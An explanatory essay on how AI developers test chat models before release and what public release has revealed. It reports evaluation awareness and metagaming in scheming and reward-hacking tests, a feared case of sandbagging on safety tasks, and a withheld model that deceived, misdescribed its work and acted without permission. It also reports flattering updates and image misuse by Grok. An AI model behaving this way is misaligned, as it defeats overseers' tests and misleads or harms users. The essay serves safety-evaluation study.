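Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution during the test. Volkswagen's engineers designed the cars to cheat, but a language model may behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, because it has learned from its training what tests look like. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

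Williams and colleagues used several methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognizes tests. They first gave records of conversations and tasks to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. This shows only that the model can tell the difference when asked, which matters less if it doesn't think about the question while working.

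The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote out before acting. In tests designed to tempt it into scheming, it stated that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. They then looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about who is checking the work and what they want to see. It appeared in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the tests for reward hacking (gaining a high score without doing the task as intended), but in about 0.1% of real conversations. AI monitors rated how much this reasoning had affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 51 in the scheming tests, 73 in the reward hacking tests, and below 0.1 in real use.

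These results undermine the most important alignment tests more than any shortage of trials does. Running more tests reduces random error, but if a model behaves better whenever it notices a test, more trials won't correct that bias. The measurements also depend on the model writing down its thoughts, so a model that recognised a test and didn't mention it would look the same as one that hadn't noticed.

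OpenAI has acknowledged a version of this problem in GPT-6 Astra. It wrote in the model's system card (its published safety report) that if Astra secretly tried to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer quotes this admission, along with Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and says he is very worried that Astra is already sandbagging on safety tasks it dislikes. This is a worry rather than a finding, and he may be wrong. But when a developer can't detect sandbagging, a reassuring test result doesn't rule it out.

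### Testing new models on old conversations

OpenAI has tried to reduce all of these problems with a method called deployment simulation, which it presented in June 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and removes identifying information.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write the next reply.
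3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. AI graders count the known kinds, and OpenAI uses the resulting rates as its forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

For example, if a user had asked GPT-5.2 to find a train time and then complained about the answer, GPT-5.4 would receive the conversation up to and including the complaint and respond to it. The conversation would show few signs of being a test, because a real person wrote the user's messages. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, nearly the same as its rate for real conversations.

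Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm. Most of the other nine involved deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. The study excluded business customers, outside software that uses the models, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, so its forecasts apply to ordinary chat.

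The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Their main results use the April forecasts. Filing before they looked kept them from adjusting the forecasts to fit the outcomes, but when OpenAI had to decide in March whether to release the model, it had only the forecasts from the weaker simulation.

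### How good were the forecasts?

Across the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the researchers could compare the simulation with the older Challenging Prompts in 13 cases where the rate of some harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not register a change.

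This is a good result from a small sample. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one model whose outcomes were unknown when the researchers fixed their forecasts. The simulation got all four right, while the older tests got two. In the 14 cases where rates changed less, the older tests got nine right and the simulation got eight.

A much easier way to forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Assuming no change works well when rates change little, but the developer can't know in advance how much they will change, and it most needs to know about large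 changes.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

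The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which nobody could have learned from the old rate. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. The problem had tripled, but a developer relying on that forecast would have thought it was nearly solved.

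To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. A faithful simulation would have produced the same rates as real use. The rates differed for the categories with the largest errors, so most of the error came from differences between OpenAI's test set-up and its live service. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it believes was the main difference. If it is right, forecasts for later models should be more accurate.

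The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate would occur almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, so OpenAI still uses red-teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe harms.

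The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for, although there is only one example. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automated audit found it. OpenAI would have known before the launch if it had been using the method. But calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so the example is only weak evidence that the audit would notice something rare.

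### Each release supplies the next test

Deployment simulation complicates the dispute because it is a way to investigate a model before release that relies on records of earlier releases. OpenAI could test GPT-5.4 realistically because millions of people had already talked to GPT-5.2. Simulation also makes learning by deployment more useful, since the developer can use the same records to learn what went wrong with one model and to find faults in the next before anyone encounters them.

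A company can replay conversations only if it has already released a product, which advocates of iterative deployment can fairly count in their favour. But the method also makes it harder for a company with a popular product to justify using a new release to find out what it could have learned from the conversations it already has.

Old records are less useful when the new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. If a chatbot gains access to users' email for the first time, earlier conversations won't show what people will ask it to do with that access. Records also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week during one model's release than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions during that time may explain some of this.

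Outsiders can do some of this work without a company's private records. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. From these forecasts, the researchers could tell which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside testers also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error on the deception categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

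These results are weaker but still surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two or three years old. They suggest that a new company or an outside assessor could learn a fair amount about a chat model before its first release. But WildChat might work less well for other companies' models, because its users were all talking to ChatGPT.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems that change all the time. Giving an unreleased agent access to the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead has another AI model simulate those systems' responses, using the original records and a copy of the code as it was at the time. In a study of about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, an AI judge was shown pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of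 the time when the simulating model had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model had all of it.

These records came from employees, so the public did not have to supply them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the same approach on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. Astra set off about half as many high-severity warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. That is useful for comparing the two models, but by the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

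### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass-or-fail test that tries each prompt once usually can't distinguish a prompt that never produces a dangerous answer from one that produces it once in a thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to use such low probabilities to estimate risks that a small test can't show directly.

The researchers measure how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, either by running the prompt many times or by calculating the likelihood from the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. They then look only at the worst prompts, because most of the risk comes from those. The worst prompt in 1,000 will usually be more likely to produce the behaviour than the worst in 100. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability of the behaviour that only one prompt in *n* reaches, the researchers found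 that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by about the same proportion each time *n* increases tenfold.

For example, suppose that the worst prompt in 100 works once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10,000 tries. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000, or one success in 460 tries, and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, or one success in 60. The developer can therefore roughly estimate how often a dangerous prompt will work without having seen it. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten worst prompts in the test.

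They tested this on versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of settings, including tests with as few as 100 prompts, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give the developer false confidence.

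An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten can still be good enough for a decision. If a developer learns that a dangerous answer is likely to appear between the ten-thousandth and the hundred-thousandth request, the developer can expect it on the first day of release.

In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of judging whole answers, because it took less work. In a smaller experiment with whole answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

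The main weakness is that Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the "release" prompts from the same source, but real attackers notice what almost worked, change it, and share the improved version. The method therefore gives a reasonable forecast of what happens when many more people try the same kinds of things, but it can't predict what they will do after someone discovers a better trick. The researchers also never went beyond a thousandfold increase in scale, and a release to hundreds of millions of people can be a much larger jump.

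### What tests have caught in time

OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, the clearest public case of tests stopping a release. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately describe what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, and used outside tools and services even when that could be unsafe.

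GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at finishing its work, and the two changes may well be connected. A model that tries harder to get past obstacles will sometimes try to get past those that people put there on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the choice as a trade-off. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company decided to keep the underlying model, look for the cause of the problem, and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

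OpenAI's tests were well suited to finding this kind of fault. The company had already seen other models overstep their instructions, so it knew what to look for. It also only had to show that the new model was worse than the old one, which takes far fewer trials than showing that a failure is extremely rare. If a model oversteps in 10% of tasks and its predecessor in 5%, testing each on several hundred tasks is usually enough to detect the difference.

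Since OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can compare the test results with its behaviour in public. The model may have been less dangerous than it appeared in testing. Even then, users would have lost little by its being withheld, because GPT-6.2 Astra followed in less than two months.

Testing can also change the form of a release without stopping it. In September OpenAI announced that it would make GPT-6 Astra available but initially restrict its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. OpenAI was responding to what the model could do, as Anthropic was when it limited Claude Mythos Preview. Tests work best for this kind of finding, because a single success proves that a model has a dangerous ability. Repeated failures don't prove that it lacks one, since the model may be sandbagging or the testers may not have found the right approach.

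### Which risks can developers test for?

Testing works best for risks that come from the model's own behaviour, happen fairly often, and take a known form. The table sorts the main risks by how much a developer could learn about them with the methods available in 2026.

| How far testable before release | Risk | What limits the test |
|---|---|---|
| Largely | Ability to help with known weapons or to break into software | The model may hide its ability, or testers may fail to draw it out |
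| Largely | Common misbehaviour in ordinary chat | Errors in the simulation and the graders |
| Largely | A new model overstepping its instructions more often than the last | The cost of running long tasks |
| In part | Failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages | Forecasts can be wrong by a factor of ten or more |
| In part | Attacks by people who adapt to the safeguards | Red teams find some of the tricks that the public will find |
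| In part | Behaviour with tools that no earlier model had | There are no records to replay |
| In part | Deliberate deception of testers | The model may not write down its intentions |
| Only through mass use | Which uses become popular, including new kinds of fraud | People have not yet chosen |
| Only through mass use | Changes in how people learn, work and trust each other | The effects take months or years and depend on how others respond |

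Some harms belong in more than one row. OpenAI's graders count replies that encourage people to depend on the chatbot emotionally. The simulation forecast 10.6 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the true figure was 32.1. Better simulation may well reduce that error. But a count of replies doesn't show how many lonely people have stopped seeing their friends. Such withdrawal can take months of conversation, while the simulation stops after a single reply. A developer could learn more by following a few hundred volunteers for half a year, though it would have to delay the release or accept that the study describes an older model.

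Even a long trial with volunteers can't reproduce effects that depend on how many people use a model. Teachers may not notice if three students in a school hand in essays written by AI, but if most students do, the school will probably change how it sets and marks work, and students will then use the model differently. Fraudsters likewise change their messages once banks learn to recognise the old ones.

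## What public release has revealed, and at what cost

OpenAI first offered outside access to one of its models through an API in June 2020, and more than six years of releases have followed. Five episodes from that period are documented well enough to examine what the developer learned, whether it could have learned it earlier, who was harmed, and how long the correction took.

### Medical spam instead of propaganda

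OpenAI's best example of learning from release is its first, GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading articles. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 OpenAI had caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including producing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

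OpenAI also found that it had based a safeguard on a wrong guess. It had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because propagandists had usually written long articles by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer texts, the cap made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts boosting a misleading story might be the greater danger. Academic safety tests didn't match what its staff were seeing. Some used multiple-choice questions, for example, although customers were asking for free text. OpenAI built its own software to detect hate speech, self-harm and other forbidden content, and used it to filter training data.

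OpenAI changed a safeguard, its tests and its training data because of what it saw, which is how learning by deployment is supposed to work. But it had already listed spam as a concern about GPT-2 in 2019, and sellers of fake medicines had been sending spam since the 1990s. The company mostly learned from release how common each kind of misuse was, which is still useful because a small safety team has to decide what to work on first. The lesson about length came from a pilot with a few customers, so it didn't require a general release.

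Nobody knows how much harm the spam did, and OpenAI did not estimate how many people received it or bought anything. It also gave no dates for its corrections, though it admitted it was slow where it had no clear policy. As with GPT-2, OpenAI may have found little propaganda partly because it could not detect all of it. The original fear of propaganda looks premature but not baseless. In May 2024 OpenAI reported shutting down five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience through its models.

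### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, at first for people on a waiting list. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. Within days users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them, or insisted that the year was still 2022. On 16 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour exchange in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions and answers, which stopped most of this behaviour.

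Microsoft had learned that the model went astray in long sessions, especially after 15 or more questions. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to believe, because testers could have found them by having long conversations with the model. Microsoft had also been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India, and in November 2022 a user complained on the company's support forum that the chatbot was rude and had said that reporting it was useless. That version may have run on a different model, but the complaint was a good reason to investigate.

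Microsoft had already been surprised by a chatbot in 2016, when it withdrew Tay from Twitter within a day after users had got it to write racist abuse. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives Tay as an example of unintended uses that appear only after deployment. That description fits Tay, but by 2023 Microsoft should have expected people to provoke its new chatbot.

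Bing seems to have done little lasting harm. The users were mostly adults who knew they were trying something new, and Microsoft hosted the model, so it could impose the limit ten days after launch.

### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

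OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in some detail how this happened. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had found the company's first explanation rather thin, but he compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

OpenAI had put the update through several kinds of test:

- Automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality, generally looked good.
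- Safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions about suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one, people seemed to like the update.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in any of the evaluations it used to decide on a launch. Its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" when it relied on good numbers despite the testers' doubts.

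The cause is awkward for the idea of learning by deployment, because OpenAI was learning from its users how to please them. It had started rewarding the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test could not catch the mistake because it also measured whether people liked the answers.

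This was avoidable. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had shown that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and that training on such preferences can make models more sycophantic. A tester could have given the model a series of terrible business plans and counted how many it praised.

OpenAI corrected the update quickly. Staff monitored it over the weekend and by Sunday could see something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch despite good measurements, to test for sycophancy, and to announce even small updates.

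One of the biggest lessons OpenAI reported was that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, far more than they had a year earlier. OpenAI did learn this from people's use of ChatGPT, but it could have done so by studying existing conversations, without giving any of those users a faulty model.

The rollback left the older GPT-4o in place, which also had problems. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 that connects at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Some of these cases involved other models, and the connection does not prove that the conversations caused the deaths. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT almost ten months later, in February 2026.

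### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. The percentages look tiny, but they represent many people because ChatGPT has so many users. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* pointed out that Altman had put the number of users at 800 million a week. By August 2026 it was about 900 million, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

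| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The last column assumes that the 2025 rates still held in 2026. Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows can't be added together.

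These are rough estimates. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector produces many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. If its system wrongly flagged 0.035% of users for psychosis or mania, half of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The system will also have missed people who showed no clear signs.

The estimates show how many people a bad answer could hurt, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In a 2023 federal survey, about 1.4% of American adults reported having made a suicide plan in the past year. A product with 800 million users would have many such people among them even if it had no effect on them, and some may have benefited from talking to it.

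OpenAI used the estimates to improve its models. More than 170 clinicians helped it define good answers and judge the results. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. According to Digital Trends, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London have since found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce has found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions.

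Only mass use could have shown OpenAI how many people in distress would turn to ChatGPT, but the company could have known beforehand that some would. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. OpenAI already tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests only in October 2025. ChatGPT had been public for nearly three years by then, and people had been having such conversations with it for years. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly.

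### Grok's images of real people

Users of the social network X can publicly prompt Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any posted picture with Grok. Users began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, with requests to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It did not determine how many were made from photographs of real people, so the number of victims is unknown. On 9 January 2026 X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies, and less than a week later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in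 revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested the chatbot afterwards found that it still often made such edits, even when they said that the person had not agreed.

xAI seems to have learned little or nothing from this that it could not have known beforehand. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed since at least 2019. Grok's video tool had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift in August 2025, and that month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, warned that xAI's image generator could easily be used for this purpose. A tester could have confirmed the danger in a few minutes with a photograph of a willing colleague.

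Unlike Bing's users, most of the victims were bystanders who had done nothing except appear in a photograph. They gained nothing from the feature and had no settings they could use to protect themselves.

### What a developer needs in order to learn

xAI had millions of users and learned very little. OpenAI learned a good deal from a pilot with a few customers. The number of people exposed clearly matters less than how the developer has prepared to learn from them.

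A developer can't monitor the right things until it has defined what would count as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty in auditing AI systems after release. They describe a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it was biased against Black defendants, because it wrongly labelled more of them as dangerous. Its maker replied that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness. Definitions of safety are even vaguer, and many researchers assume they will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. In April 2025 OpenAI had no agreed measure of sycophancy to weigh against users' thumbs-up ratings.

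Vadlamani and colleagues propose stating each requirement as a limit, continuously estimating the probability that the system is breaking it, and intervening when the probability gets too high. This would have helped with GPT-4o if somebody had set a limit on flattery, but it helps less with harms that nobody has defined.

Monitoring also needs a comparison so that the developer can tell what the model changed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* covers OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026. In nearly half of the conversations where ChatGPT suggested a break, the teenager took one or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as evidence that its measures work. But many of these teenagers would have stopped within five minutes anyway, and nobody can tell how many without looking at similar conversations where ChatGPT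 didn't suggest a break.

Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, explain that a small pilot is good for discovering unexpected problems but poor for measuring effects. To measure an effect, they say, researchers should assign people at random to the new system or the old one, and publish beforehand what they will measure. If researchers only compare outcomes before and after a launch, they may credit the system with a change that was already under way. Wilder and Zhou are writing about projects for charities and public agencies, but the same statistical reasoning applies to chatbots. OpenAI's claim that an update to GPT-5 cut bad answers in real mental health conversations by 65% has this weakness, because users and their questions may have changed as well. OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of difficult conversations avoid it, because the conversations stay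 the same.

Large developers are well placed to run proper trials. Suppose that a new model raised the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week from 0.15% to 0.18%. A company would need about 290,000 people in each group of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Most hospitals could not recruit that many people, but it is less than a thousandth of ChatGPT's users. Companies often release updates gradually, so if they chose at random who had to wait, they would have a comparison group without keeping anyone waiting longer.

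A study of a release's effects would also have to measure the right outcome. Wilder and Zhou point out that researchers tend to use whatever data a digital platform already records, and want them to show how those data relate to people's welfare. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering update had a comparison group but didn't measure the right outcome.

Detecting a clear warning sign does not prevent harm unless somebody acts on it. In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring caught an account with conversations about violence, and the company banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the person behind it killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The decision about whether to tell the police was harder than it looks in hindsight, since a company that reported every violent fantasy would send them after many harmless people. Altman later apologised publicly for the failure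 to alert the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

Bing's chatbot is a less tragic example. After February 2023, every developer could have known that long conversations need their own tests. OpenAI had particular reason to know, because the chatbot ran on its model. Yet when OpenAI announced a new set of long, difficult conversations for testing in October 2025, it still described them as an especially challenging setting.

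Publishing what a release revealed lets other developers learn from it without repeating the experiment on their own users. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is the best example, since any company that trains on user ratings can use it. OpenAI has a weaker record of publishing regular statistics. In March 2022 it said it was exploring ways to share figures on safety incidents that year. Its first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, with updates every six months.

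### Harms that leave little trace

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR reports that her parents, best friend and therapist had not known how ill she was. Months later, the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had been using as a therapist called Harry.

OpenAI had stored that conversation all along, but a developer's records don't show what happens to a user afterwards. Someone who has died looks the same in the logs as someone who has cancelled their subscription. Her family knew about her death but not the conversation, so nobody could connect the two until the friend opened the laptop. Much of what the public knows about such cases comes from journalists. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, for instance, reports users' own accounts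 of delusions they developed while talking to ChatGPT.

Dependence is even harder to see, because in a company's usage figures it looks like success. A person who talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening instead of meeting friends looks like a loyal customer. To find out whether the chatbot is doing harm, somebody has to ask about the rest of that person's life.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned them to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more, and there was no comparison group without the chatbot. Still, the study shows that looking beyond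 chat logs takes little effort. It appeared in March 2025, a month before the update that made ChatGPT more flattering.

Harms to society as a whole may not appear in any one company's records. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, by Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes harms in a model's output from those that arise when an organisation acts on the output, and from those that build up across a population. For example, a speech recogniser may make more mistakes with Black speakers. If a court uses it for transcripts, the mistakes enter the record, and if many courts do so, existing inequalities in justice may grow. The developer can measure the error rate but doesn't see how the errors affect trials. Raman and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose whom they supply, and want the businesses that build models into their products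 to study the effects on users. They also observe that regulation mostly targets acute harms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives priority to serious incidents, which would not include a slow decline in how well pupils write.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. Vadlamani and colleagues list the main kinds of auditor and what each can usually see. A company's own staff can inspect everything, regulators and trusted assessors see part of it, and academics, campaigners and ordinary users see only the model's inputs and outputs. But users also see the consequences, which the company's staff do not.

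Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers with more than a dozen accounts. It found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when a teenager's account discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI objected that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. According to The Indian Express, the group answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. So few accounts can't show how often the alerts fail. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many alerts it sends and how long they take.

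### What the record supports

| Case | What release taught | Could the developer have known before? | Who was hurt | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020–22 | Which kinds of misuse were common | The kinds, mostly; how common they were, no | Unknown; probably people who received spam | Not reported |
| Bing, February 2023 | The model went astray in long conversations | Yes, by holding some | A few users, mildly | 10 days |
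| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Training on users' approval had produced flattery | Yes; testers had doubts and nobody measured it | Unknown; possibly vulnerable users | About 5 days |
| Users in distress, estimates of October 2025 | How many people were at risk | That some would be, yes; how many, no | Users and their families; how far ChatGPT was to blame is disputed | Nearly 3 years until the new standard tests |
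| Grok, December 2025 – January 2026 | Almost nothing | Yes, in minutes | Many bystanders, including children | About 3 weeks, and then incompletely |

In all five cases, the developer could have discovered the basic danger without a general release, but it needed one to learn how common the danger was. That information was valuable in two of the cases. The record therefore supports close monitoring after release much more strongly than releasing a model to discover what is wrong with it.

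Companies seem to have corrected failures faster when the failures were more visible. Microsoft and OpenAI reacted within days when users were posting screenshots of embarrassing chatbot responses. The harm to people in distress was far more serious, but it happened in private, and the standard tests didn't cover it for years. OpenAI's argument that early failures do little harm because developers can fix them quickly fits Bing well but not the mental health cases.

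Five cases are too few for firm conclusions, and they aren't a fair sample. When a test catches a fault before release, the developer usually fixes it and says nothing, so the public mostly hears about faults that testing missed. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare exception. This underreporting makes investigation before release look less effective than it is. The record also makes release look safer than it is, because it contains only the harms that somebody noticed. But it leaves out what people gained from these products, which in ChatGPT's case may well be a great deal.

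Aviation has a partial remedy for this. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. AI developers could report the faults they catch before release in the same way, which would let people compare the faults testing finds with those it misses.

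## Whether mistakes can be undone and whether early failures predict later ones

Microsoft restricted Bing's chatbot within ten days of its launch, and OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model flatter users after about five. Learning by deployment is most attractive when a company can correct a mistake this quickly, and much less attractive if the harm continues after the company withdraws the product or if the lesson doesn't apply to the stronger model that comes next.

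### The value of waiting to find out

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed how to compare acting now with waiting when a decision is irreversible, such as whether to clear a forest for farmland. An owner who keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year, but clearing it is permanent. If biologists will know by next year whether its plants have medical uses, keeping the forest for now is worth more than a simple average of the possible outcomes suggests, because the owner can choose after learning the answer. Economists call the extra amount option value, or quasi-option value in Arrow and Fisher's version.

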